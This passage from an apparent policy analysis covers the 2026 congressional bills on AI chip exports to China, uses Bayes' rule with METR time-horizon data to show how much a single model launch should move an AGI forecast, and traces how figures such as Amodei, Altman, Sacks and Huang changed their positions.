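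The activist Laura Loomer warned that if Democrats won the House, their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, could use the bill to approve chip sales to China. She misunderstood the bill, since the power to review a licence lets Congress obstruct a sale but not order one. Even that power may be modest, because under the procedure for arms sales, the president can veto a resolution that blocks a sale, and opponents then need two thirds of both chambers to override the veto.

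By December the bill also contained a ban, which Bloomberg reporter Maggie Eastland described as stopping sales of Blackwell-calibre chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) had described a revised text with a permanent ban, so the two accounts may concern different drafts.

The difference matters to anyone who supports denying China advanced chips because of an AGI forecast. An 18-month ban starting in January 2027 would last until the middle of 2028. That covers the years Amodei thought would be decisive, but someone who expects AGI in 2035 would need Congress to renew the ban several times. Neither version would automatically stop sales of the H200, the chip one generation older than Blackwell that prompted much of the anger. Trump had repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell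 chips, so the ban would mainly prevent him or a successor from reversing that position.

The Match Act, sponsored in the Senate by Ricketts, deals with Huawei's supply rather than Nvidia's sales. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan for matching controls. If that failed, the administration would apply American controls to foreign companies' exports. The Dutch toolmaker ASML could lose a lot of revenue, since it expected about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Negotiators made one concession to toolmakers, replacing an earlier draft's ban on servicing restricted machines already in China with a requirement to get American permission.

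The Match Act also gives the hawks an answer to Huang's most frequent objection, that keeping Nvidia out of China gave Huawei a protected home market. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* considered this the strongest argument against the hawks. But the protected market is worth less to Huawei if it cannot get the tools to make more chips. This answer depends on allied governments cooperating and on Chinese toolmakers remaining well behind, and neither is certain.

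### How the bills gained momentum

By July, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced versions of all three bills, and Wicker's committee leadership was preparing to put them into the Senate's defence bill, according to Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The GAIN AI Act had never had that much support in the House. In late September, Nvidia and AMD were still asking the administration to have the chip-sales provisions removed or changed, according to a Politico report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*.

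Lau and colleagues recounted that pressure then grew after The New York Times reported on a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips to China. According to the newspaper, US intelligence officials suspected her of being a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), Huang acknowledged an affair with her in November but said he had never believed she was a spy, and Beijing called the espionage allegations unfounded.

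The licensing records that Mast released on 19 November bore more directly on the bills. They showed that BIS had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon had by then listed both companies as linked to China's military. Nvidia and AMD had shipped none of the approved chips by May, but the records gave Congress a good reason to want a say in licensing, whatever the truth about Megaspeed.

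The elections on 3 November had also given Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. Jeffries, who was about to become speaker, said he would work to keep the chip provisions in the final defence bill, and the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, also voiced support. Republicans had an incentive to settle the terms while they still held the majority. The White House had fought the GAIN AI Act and did not endorse the new bills, but its officials gave technical advice on the Match Act and added the overseas data centre provisions to the AI Overwatch Act.

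### The Commerce Department's limits on Southeast Asia

While Congress was negotiating, the Commerce Department tightened its own rules with an interim rule of 16 November that limited Chinese developers' ability to rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Lawmakers had been especially worried about such rentals in Malaysia and Singapore. Eastland called the rule a first step towards keeping Chinese companies away from clusters large enough to train advanced models, and reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the department to issue it.

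On 23 November the department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List. A listing can quickly stop a known intermediary, but it doesn't affect those that officials have not yet identified, and the owners of a listed company may set up another. The rental rule covers the activity itself, so it should be harder to avoid if cloud companies find out who their customers really are.

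Congress had a reason to legislate even though the department had acted. A later administration could withdraw the interim rule as easily as Trump's had abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, but undoing the provisions in the AI Overwatch Act would take a new law.

### Nvidia changes its mind about tracking chips

The Chip Security Act had also changed since Senator Cotton introduced it in May 2025. His version required chips to verify their location. The version that negotiators approved would have the Commerce Department require companies to use either location tracking or some form of inventory monitoring.

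Nvidia and other members of an industry group had argued that tracking was untested and might be technically impossible. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software, which Nvidia described as new technology, can report where processors are so that the US government can audit them. Three days later, Huang told senators that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", as quoted in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

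The announcement badly weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, at least for customers who cooperate. Tracking is less useful against smugglers, who have good reason to disconnect a server diverted to China or remove the software, although a chip that stops reporting would give auditors something to investigate. Nvidia's requirement also covers only neoclouds, and the company could drop it once the pressure eased. A legal requirement would prevent that and apply to Nvidia's competitors too. Neither would detect Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, which is why the hawks also wanted limits on remote access.

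### The position in December 2026

On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the three bills to the defence package. People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the leaders of both chambers had already agreed, that Scott's approval was the last one needed, and that the bills had changed very little.

Scott then opened a televised hearing with Huang by saying that "our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang said that the most advanced chips should go to American companies. Banks asked him why, in that case, Nvidia had lobbied so hard against the GAIN AI Act. Huang replied that he did not remember calling the bill detrimental and did not know its details.

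Neither chamber had voted on the final package, which negotiators expected to publish within days. Congress had passed a defence bill every year for the previous fifty years, so the three measures were likely to become law, but Trump had not publicly promised to sign them.

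## How much one model launch should change a timeline forecast

Some participants in the debate, such as Sriram Krishnan after GPT-5, treated a single launch as strong evidence about when AGI would arrive. Forecasters can use Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, to calculate how much a launch should change their estimate of the probability of AGI by a given date. For most launches, the change is a few percentage points.

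### Bayes' rule

The rule is simplest when it compares two hypotheses and states their probabilities as odds:

odds after the launch = odds before the launch × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Suppose a forecaster thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. If a new model's score is twice as likely under fast progress, the odds become 2 to 1, or a 67% probability of fast progress. If the score is equally likely under both, the ratio is 1 and the forecast should not change, even if the model is impressive.

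A launch should change a timeline forecast only to the extent that it is surprising. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 30% and is 95% sure that the next big model will be good. Today's forecast must equal the average of her possible forecasts after the launch, weighted by their probabilities. So if a good model would raise her forecast to 31%, a bad one must lower it to 11% (0.95 × 31 + 0.05 × 11 = 30). If the average were higher than 30%, she would already expect to raise her forecast, and should do so now. Someone who says "the next model will shorten my timeline" has made the mistake of putting off a change they already expect to make.

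The rule constrains the direction of a forecast more than its precision. A reader asked the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo and others run, whether another year of data should make its forecast more certain. The group answered that it should on average, but that uncertainty could easily grow. If the data suggested a later date, the probability would spread over more years.

### A worked example with o3 and GPT-5

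METR reported in January 2026 that o3 had a time horizon of 121 minutes and that GPT-5, which OpenAI released 113 days later, had a time horizon of 214 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 117 to 480. A forecaster might think it equally likely that horizons double every 89 days (METR's rate for models since 2024) or every 207 days (its original long-run rate).

1. The faster trend predicts 121 × 2^(113/89) = 292 minutes for GPT-5. The slower one predicts 121 × 2^(113/207) = 177 minutes.
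2. Assume the measurement error is log-normal, meaning that it follows a bell curve when horizons are on a logarithmic scale. The interval from 117 to 480 is 1.41 wide in natural logarithms. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 0.36.
3. The measured 214 minutes is 0.86 standard deviations below the faster prediction and 0.53 above the slower one.
4. The likelihood ratio in favour of the slower trend is e^((0.86² − 0.53²)/2), or about 1.26.
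5. Even odds become 1.26 to 1, which is 56% for the slower trend and 44% for the faster one.

Suppose the forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2029 if the faster trend holds and a 10% chance if the slower one does. Her overall forecast then falls from 25% before GPT-5 to 23% afterwards.

The calculation makes several simplifications, and some of them matter more than the launch did. The table shows the result with other inputs.

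| Change to the calculation | Likelihood ratio for the slower trend | Chance of the slower trend |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.26 | 56% |
| Add o3's own error, assuming it is independent of GPT-5's | 1.16 | 54% |
| Lower GPT-5's horizon by 20% and leave o3's alone | 3.0 | 75% |
| Use METR's original measurements, 94 minutes for o3 and 138 for GPT-5 | 2.6 | 72% |
| Use the figures of August 2025, with doubling times of 143 and 207 days | 1.09 | 52% |

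METR's interval for o3 ran from 74 to 201 minutes, so the starting point is uncertain too. But METR tests every model on the same tasks, so the errors in their estimates are related. METR (2026) therefore considers comparisons between models a little more precise than the separate intervals suggest. If the correlation between the two errors were 0.5, the slower trend would have a 57% chance.

The 20% reduction is an extreme version of METR's March 2026 correction. According to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the fitting program had penalised steep curves, which made every model's success rate appear to fall too gradually as tasks got longer. Removing the penalty changed recent models' horizons more than earlier models'. If the correction had lowered the horizons of o3 and GPT-5 by the same percentage, the odds would not have changed.

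The last row is the fairest test of what people should have concluded at the time, because the rates of 143 and 207 days were both public before the launch. A forecaster who had given them equal odds should have moved by two points. METR didn't calculate the 89-day rate until January 2026, so nobody could have used it in August, and the data behind it included GPT-5's own score and those of later models.

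The forecaster also needs to consider more than two trends. METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days for all models since 2023. This middle trend predicts a time horizon of 220 minutes for GPT-5, almost exactly what METR measured. If the forecaster gives all three trends equal odds beforehand, her odds after GPT-5 are 39% for the middle trend, 34% for the slower one and 27% for the faster one.

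### What a series of models can show

GPT-5 did little to show which trend was right, mainly because it came only 113 days after o3. Over that period the two trends' predictions differ by a factor of 1.65, while the top of METR's interval for GPT-5 is more than twice its central estimate. After a year, the predictions would differ by a factor of 5. METR therefore cares more about the slope across many models than about any one model's horizon. It wrote that there was "little sense to care" whether a model is just below the frontier or 10% or 20% above it.

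The slope is also uncertain. In January 2026 METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Using its original tasks, it had estimated 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. When METR first suggested in 2025 that progress had sped up in 2024, the estimate rested on only six models, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. Later models supported it, and a faster trend should gain credibility in this way, over several launches.

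A comparison over a longer period can still mislead if the result depends on a few tasks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, about 300 days after o3. Starting from o3's horizon of 121 minutes, the 89-day trend predicts about 21 hours by then, and the 207-day trend predicts 5.5 hours. METR measured 12 hours, but the horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks whose descriptions are public. If we allow for an error of a factor of three in either direction, because METR's confidence intervals are wider for the strongest models, the full set of tasks favours the faster trend by about 1.6 to 1, while the private tasks alone favour the slower one by more than 5 to 1.

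There was no sign that Anthropic had cheated. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thought Opus 4.6 was simply very good at a handful of machine-learning problems among them. METR's researcher also found that if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, a strictly better performance, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on easy tasks, the curve fitted to its results would have dropped more steeply.

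Critics had already complained about the small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted 14 tasks of between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 fell, and objected to drawing large conclusions from them about AGI timelines or the race with China. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* pointed out that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and the much better Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlapped substantially. Both objections are right about individual models and short periods, but they are weaker against the long trend, because horizons have grown from seconds to hours and a twofold error hardly changes the slope.

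METR's January revision raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but researchers had timed people on only five of the 31. By May 2026 the strongest models had reached the limit of what the tasks could measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models without a published horizon.

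GPT-5's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was about two months behind the index's trend, and METR's original measurement put the model almost exactly on the long-run trend in time horizons. Neither result is surprising enough to move a forecast of AGI by years.

### When one launch should count for more

A launch deserves more weight when it tests something that earlier models could not, especially a new method. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning models, forecasters had years of evidence about larger pretraining runs but almost none about what large-scale reinforcement learning could do. A good result was therefore evidence about every later model built the same way. OpenAI's o1 provided the first such evidence in September 2024, and o3 showed three months later that the gains continued.

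o3 was therefore a reasonable cause to shorten a timeline, even after a discount for the expensive demonstration on ARC-AGI-1. How much to shorten it depends on whether the new method moved the trend forward once or made it permanently steeper. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in ten years. A one-time jump worth six months of progress brings it six months closer, but a permanent doubling of the speed brings it five years closer. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research researcher who revised his forecast after GPT-5, thought the data up to August 2025 were consistent with a one-time jump at o3 and something closer to the historical pace afterwards.

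DeepSeek used a similar method for R1, but o1 had already shown four months earlier that the method worked. The new information was how simple the method could be and how quickly a Chinese company could apply it. Someone who had known nothing of o1 could justifiably have shortened their timeline in January 2025, though they should have made most of that change when o1 came out. For anyone who had followed o1, R1 was mostly news about the US–China gap. DeepSeek's low training cost added little new information because it was close to the existing trend.

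A failed scale-up also deserves extra weight. If a company multiplies the computing power behind a model and gets little improvement, that contradicts the belief that more computing brings more capability. GPT-4.5 was a better test of that belief than GPT-5, which OpenAI had probably not scaled up. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and stopped offering it to developers in July. Someone whose timeline depended on ever larger pretraining runs should have lengthened it that spring.

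When a long-predicted result fails to appear, that can also be strong evidence, but only against people who gave it a high probability. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that events will clearly falsify Anthropic's prediction by the middle of 2027. How strong that evidence would be depends on the probability Anthropic had in mind, which its statements left unclear. Suppose the chance of powerful AI arriving by early 2027 is 60% on one view and 5% on another. If it does not arrive, the likelihood ratio in favour of the second view is 0.95 ÷ 0.40, or 2.4. If the chance on the first view were only 10%, the ratio would be 1.06, and the missed date would be almost no evidence against that view.

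GPT-5 was evidence against the fastest forecasts. By one reader's measurement of a graph that accompanied "AI 2027", the forecast's accelerating curve implied an 80% time horizon of about four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Horizons would have had to double about every 44 days to reach four hours by then, but by METR's figures even Opus 4.6 reached only a little over an hour. A forecaster who relied on that curve should have lengthened her timeline after GPT-5, but the result did not contradict a forecast of AGI around 2035.

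### How people misread launches

Product names are poor evidence of progress because the seller chooses them. A forecaster should ask how likely OpenAI was to release a model like GPT-5 that summer if progress was fast, and how likely if it was slow. A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested that OpenAI had wanted a small model that could match its competitors cheaply, while it kept developing better ones. If so, a modest GPT-5 was likely in either case, and the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

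People can also make progress look fast or slow by choosing which earlier model to compare a new one with. In METR's January table, GPT-5's horizon is 61 times the original GPT-4's 3.5 minutes, but less than twice o3's. The growth rates over the two periods are nearly the same, with horizons growing at an average rate of one doubling every 148 days from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and one every 137 days from o3 to GPT-5.

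The most serious mistake is to count one result several times. If a forecaster reads ten articles about GPT-5's horizon and treats each as a new result with a likelihood ratio of 1.26, she multiplies the ratios and gets odds of about 10 to 1. Her confidence in the slower trend rises from 50% to 91%, when the evidence justifies only 56%. Krishnan, Marcus and David Sacks all wrote after the same launch, so their agreement that AGI was not imminent added little evidence beyond the reasons each of them gave. Benchmarks also overlap. A model that is good at mathematics will do well on several mathematics tests, so a forecaster learns less from each additional test.

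### How forecasters changed their minds

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project moved their forecasts both earlier and later after they published "AI 2027". Around the end of 2025 they published a new model of AI progress, and the press reported on their revised dates. Their median forecasts for AGI had shifted gradually. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) responded to what they saw as common misunderstandings of how far they had moved.

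Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland then shortened their timelines. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved in three months from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's moved by a similar amount. An automated coder is a system so useful that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. This milestone comes before AGI, so the date is not a forecast of AGI.

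*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the switch to METR's revised tasks first among its reasons. Such a change can have a large effect. With METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, and horizons had been doubling every 109 days since 2024. At that rate, they would reach one working month, or 167 hours, in about 560 days. With the revised tasks, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes and the doubling time was 89 days, which shortens the wait to about 440 days, a difference of four months without any new model release.

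In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. They felt somewhat more confident because they had improved their model and had more evidence. Their original model had relied on METR's time horizons. That measure had run out of hard tasks, so they sensibly added methods based on how much AI speeds up programmers' work and on AI companies' revenue.

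The group's forecasts also depend on an assumption about how quickly the doublings will speed up, which no launch can settle. METR noted that changing this number in the AI Futures model can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. A forecaster who guesses this number is left with more uncertainty than she can remove by tracking every release.

Greenblatt forecasts a later milestone, the full automation of AI research. In August 2025 he lowered his probability of reaching it by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. That reduced the odds by a factor of 1.9, compared with 1.26 in the example, but he was responding to eight months of evidence rather than one model. In the discussion at Redwood Research, he told a reader that the update "isn't mostly from GPT-5" and conceded that the title of his post, which named GPT-5 first, could have been more accurate.

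His reasoning shows how the same evidence can affect forecasts for near and distant dates differently. He thought full automation by 2029 would probably require AI to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. To get there, the length of tasks AI could complete would have to double every 96 days, and he expected it to double about every 170. He lowered his estimate for 2033 only from 50% to 45%. Progress had not been unusually fast, but its steadiness through 2025 partly made up for this by making him more confident that the trend would continue for years.

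He later reversed the change. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, almost twice his previous estimate and higher than his January 2025 one. He now expected AI to perform much better on very large programming tasks whose results are easy to check. He had new evidence, so the reversal does not show that he was wrong in August. But he also described his guesses as "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning that they changed when he reconsidered them. If an expert's forecast can move several points on reconsideration, a two-point change after a launch is too small to distinguish from that instability.

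### When a changed forecast should change a plan

Greenblatt argued that moderate differences in timelines matter little for planning, and that medians of 15 years and 6 years call for broadly similar plans. He considered the chance of very short timelines more important. He thought people should potentially change their strategy substantially if the probability that AI will fully automate AI research within three years rose from 20% to 50%.

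A simple calculation supports him on small changes. Suppose a policy costs 10 units and brings a benefit of 50 units if AGI arrives by 2029, but none otherwise. It is worthwhile if the chance of AGI by then is above 20%. A forecaster who moves from 25% to 23% after a launch should keep supporting it. One who moves from 21% to 19% should switch to opposing it, but continuing to support it would mean an expected loss of only 0.5 units, because the expected benefit is still 9.5. If the chance rises to 50%, the expected benefit is 25 units, and opposing the policy means giving up an expected net gain of 15.

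Readers objected that larger differences in the median matter for slow projects. One had heard funders turn down work on human reproductive genetics because they expected AGI to come too soon for the work to be useful. For such a project, a 40% chance of AGI within 20 years is very different from a 90% chance.

Chip denial is closer to this example than to the AI safety work Greenblatt mostly had in mind. A median forecast of 6 years could place AGI before China can make enough good chips, while one of 15 years could place it after. As an exception, Greenblatt considered the chance that very powerful AI will arrive under the current administration relevant to policy.

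No 2025 launch could justify such a large change by itself. In the example, GPT-5 raised the forecaster's probability for the slower trend from 50% to 56%. To reach 95%, she would need 13 independent results of the same strength, all favouring that trend.

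## Who changed position after the 2025 releases

A new model can affect a policy debate by changing someone's beliefs, giving them a new argument for a policy they already supported, or drawing attention to the issue so that more people listen to them. Dated statements help distinguish these effects. If someone asked for the same policy before a launch, the launch did not convince them of it, even if they cite the launch afterwards.

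The table shows what each camp said about AGI timelines and chips. The last column gives each camp's most recent statement from 2026. An empty cell means a search found no dated statement.

| | Before R1 | After R1 | After GPT-5 | Latest in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amodei and Anthropic: timeline** | AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners likely by 2027 (6 January 2025) | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things most likely in 2026–2027 (29 January) | "Pretty well on track" for powerful AI by the end of 2026 (Clark, August) | |
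| **Amodei and Anthropic: chips** | Strong export controls (6 January) | Keep the controls and ban the H20 (29 January) | Access to advanced chips matters most (December) | Not selling chips to China is the "right strategy" (January) |
| **Altman and OpenAI: timeline** | OpenAI knows how to build AGI (January) | The American industry is approaching AGI, and China wants to overtake it by 2030 (March) | AGI is "not a super-useful term" (August) | |
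| **Altman and OpenAI: chips** | | Keep the controls on China, perhaps extend them to inference chips, and lift the caps for friendly countries (March) | | |
| **Sacks and Krishnan: timeline** | | | AGI is "overhyped" (Sacks, August); imminent AGI is "effectively proven wrong" (Krishnan, August) | |
| **Sacks and Krishnan: chips** | | Sell widely abroad, and sell China the H20 but not the best chips (Sacks, June and July) | Sell China "lagging chips" to take customers from Huawei (Sacks, December) | Against the AI Overwatch Act (Sacks, January) |
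| **Huang and Nvidia: timeline** | | | | |
| **Huang and Nvidia: chips** | Against the AI Diffusion Rule (January) | Leaving China would hand Huawei that market and others (June) | Against the GAIN AI Act (December) | Sell abroad within security limits, with the best chips going to America first (December) |
| **Banks, Warren and Moolenaar: timeline** | | | | |
| **Banks, Warren and Moolenaar: chips** | Close gaps in the controls on chipmaking tools (Moolenaar, December 2024) | Restrict the H20 (Moolenaar, January; Warren, February) | Serve American buyers first (Banks and Warren, September); no H200s for China (Moolenaar, December) | Ban sales of the most advanced chips (Banks and Warren, spring); limit rentals abroad (Moolenaar, November) |

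Huang and the three lawmakers did not base their chip policies on when AGI would arrive, so a model release could hardly have changed those policies by changing their timelines.

### New arguments for old positions

Amodei is the easiest to classify, because he published shortly before and shortly after R1. He and Pottinger had already called for strong export controls in The Wall Street Journal. Three weeks later, Amodei still supported controls and had not changed his forecast, but he wrote that DeepSeek's releases made controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". His new argument was that, for the first time, a Chinese company had been the one to demonstrate the expected fall in costs.

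GPT-5 did not change Anthropic's chip policy either. Chhabra (2025) testified for the company to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in December 2025 and presented access to advanced chips as the one point he wanted senators to remember. In January 2026 Amodei responded to a change in policy rather than to a new model, and seemed to be answering Lutnick's hope of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. He wrote that China would build its own chip industry "one way or another", and that selling it chips during the many years this took would only give it "a big boost" (quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026).

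Warren changed her arguments more often than anyone else in the table. In 2025 she cited the H800 loophole, then reasoning models, then American start-ups waiting for chips. At the hearing with Huang in December 2026, she said Congress should "rein in unlimited development" of AI. She added that, whatever people thought of AI regulation, no American she had met wanted the Chinese military to use American AI, according to the transcript published by Hendrix. Her case for chip controls evidently does not depend on her view of AI progress.

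For Warren and Moolenaar, R1 mainly brought attention. Moolenaar had complained about gaps in the controls a month before R1, but R1 led to a Senate bill, letters to the White House and the Commerce Department, and a House hearing within three months. Banks is harder to classify because he has no known statement from before R1. His work with Warren began before GPT-5, though. The News International's *How one executive's alleged exposure to foreign intelligence tests America's AI chip* mentions a July 2025 letter in which the two senators claimed bipartisan agreement on the strategic importance of AI hardware.

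R1 may have changed Sacks's beliefs. He said that before DeepSeek "people thought" Chinese models were years behind, but not whether he had thought so too. There is also no earlier statement of his on chips for comparison. It is clearer that GPT-5 didn't change his position on exports, because he had already been promoting them for months. The launch gave him a new argument, which he used mainly against fears of runaway AI and mass unemployment. Krishnan drew a stronger conclusion about AGI from GPT-5, but nothing he said about chips shows whether it affected his policy views.

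### Altman's change of language

Sam Altman changed how he talked about AGI. Late in 2024 he said that it might arrive in 2025, and in January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". By August he was calling AGI "not a super-useful term", as Goldman (2025) recounted in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*.

These statements are compatible, since a company can know how to build something that has a vague name. AGI is a vague term because some researchers define it as AI that matches a competent person at any cognitive task, and others as AI that matches the best expert at every task. But the term was just as vague in January, so the vagueness does not explain why Altman changed his language when he did.

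Goldman considered the launch of GPT-5 among the biggest factors in the industry's retreat from talk of AGI. Altman must have known how capable the model was before he released it, so he learned little from the launch about how close OpenAI was to AGI. But he did learn how the public would react, which gave him a reason to promise less.

Altman also had legal and political reasons to avoid the term AGI. Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, a declaration by OpenAI's board that the company had achieved AGI would restrict Microsoft's access to later technology. Microsoft was reportedly pushing to remove that clause. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, accused Altman of trying to avoid regulation, saying it was smarter for AI companies to "just talk about AGI in private with their investors".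 Tegmark offered no evidence of Altman's motives. Still, OpenAI had used the term in March, when it told the White House that the American industry was approaching AGI and asked for favourable rules on exports and copyright.

Altman's change is therefore best classified as a change of language, since he did not give a later forecast for AGI, which would have been much better evidence of a changed belief. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, is a similar case. In April he predicted AGI within three to five years, and by August he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI, advice he could give without expecting AGI any later.

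### Changes that had other causes

Huang kept his core argument after both releases and a scandal. In November 2025, three months after GPT-5, he said that China was "going to win the AI race", then softened this to "nanoseconds behind America", according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt committee slams Nvidia over shared campus with banned Huawei affiliate*. A year later he told members of Congress that the United States must not repeat "the same mistake we made with 5G", the mobile network technology that Huawei became a leading supplier of (IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*).

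Robert O'Brien had made that comparison two weeks before DeepSeek released R1, in an article published by American Global Strategies. He wrote that Trump had defeated Huawei's attempt to control the world's 5G market, while Huang held that America had lost the 5G contest. Both used 5G to warn that the world might come to rely on Huawei's AI technology.

Huang changed his position on smuggling, but no AI model caused the change. The Democratic congressman Gregory Meeks said that Huang used to dismiss claims that Nvidia's chips were being diverted to China as "hogwash", but admitted in December 2026 that some had got there (Eastland, Birnbaum and colleagues, in *US lawmakers accuse Nvidia CEO Huang of 'willful blindness' on China risks*). In his written testimony two days later, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang wrote that no company could stop smuggling alone. He also announced a chief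 compliance officer and a board committee on export controls. Congress was investigating him at the time, so he may have admitted the diversion because he could no longer deny it, rather than because he had just learned of it.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reversed his position on chip sales more clearly than anyone else in the table. At his confirmation hearing in January 2025, he responded to the news about DeepSeek by promising stronger curbs. In July he defended selling China the H20. The reasoning models released in between had made that chip more valuable to China, which was a reason to keep his promise. He linked the sales to a deal over rare-earth magnets.

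### A close race and overhyped AGI

In January 2025 the White House described an urgent race. Turkel records in *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race* that Trump responded to DeepSeek by saying the country had to be "laser-focused" on winning. Sacks put the American lead at three to six months. In August he called AGI overhyped. The administration promoted exports throughout, so its officials may have been willing to use any news to justify them.

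Sacks's January statements about the US–China gap are consistent with his August statements about the speed of AI progress. He already thought an American lead of a few months in models was too short to rely on. If no company is about to pull far ahead of the others by building an AI that improves itself, that lead will not become permanent either, and the contest to supply the world's chips and software will go on for years.

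The export policy works best if American models are only slightly ahead and no take-off is near. If they were years ahead, the United States could attract customers with the models alone. An early take-off would leave foreign customers too little time to become dependent on American chips.

In January 2026, Sacks said that America could "lose the AI race" if the states passed 1,200 different AI laws (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). This fits his view of AGI if he meant a race for customers rather than a race to build AGI. Other Republicans used the word "race" differently. Senator Tim Scott told Huang that it was "not simply about market share".

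Asking whether different news would have weakened an argument is a better test than asking whether the argument is consistent. If a modest GPT-5 made an official more confident that exports were the right policy, a spectacular one should have made her less confident. Axios quoted Sacks as acknowledging that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", but he did not say what change would make him favour fewer exports. When he discussed Nvidia's lead over Huawei, he treated even an American advantage as a reason to sell quickly.

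The argument is also much stronger for sales to friendly countries than for sales to China. If Chinese models are only months behind and chips are useful, selling chips to China may close the gap. GovAI treats export controls and export promotion as compatible, which is correct for sales to friendly countries.

### Chinese success and Chinese weakness

Supporters of export controls also defended them with apparently opposite facts, citing DeepSeek's success as a reason to tighten the rules and Huawei's low output as proof that the rules worked.

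These claims are also compatible, because DeepSeek makes models and Huawei makes chips. A Chinese company could build a good model with American chips, bought legally or smuggled, while limits on tools and memory kept Huawei from making enough chips. Amodei applied the same reasoning to DeepSeek's mixed stock of chips, arguing that without the controls they would probably all have been H100s.

Amodei denied that DeepSeek showed that the export controls had failed. Five days later, Senators Warren and Hawley called DeepSeek "an export control failure". They disagreed less than this suggests, since the senators were blaming the loophole in the 2022 rules and Amodei was praising the government for closing it. All three asked for restrictions on the H20, so their verdicts on the controls evidently had little effect on what they wanted.

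The case for controls is hard to test for a similar reason. If supporters always treat a strong Chinese model as proof of a loophole and a weak one as proof that the controls work, no model can count against the controls. Supporters could make their case testable by predicting that the US–China gap will widen once the government enforces the rules properly. If the gap did not widen, the controls would matter less than they had thought.

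Smuggling makes even that prediction difficult to check. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws about 140 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would power roughly 770,000 chips, worth about $31 billion at $40,000 each. Outsiders cannot easily verify the estimate, and it may include chips that were legal when China bought them. If most were smuggled, supporters of the controls can say that the controls have never been fairly tested. But smuggling on that scale would also undermine one of Amodei's main premises, that smugglers would struggle to hide even $10 billion of trade.

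### What caused the policy changes

R1 and other reasoning models probably had their greatest influence on the H20 licence requirement of April 2025, which targeted the chip's memory bandwidth, although officials cited only supercomputers and security as reasons. R1 does little to explain the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule in May, because the main objections to the rule predated the model.

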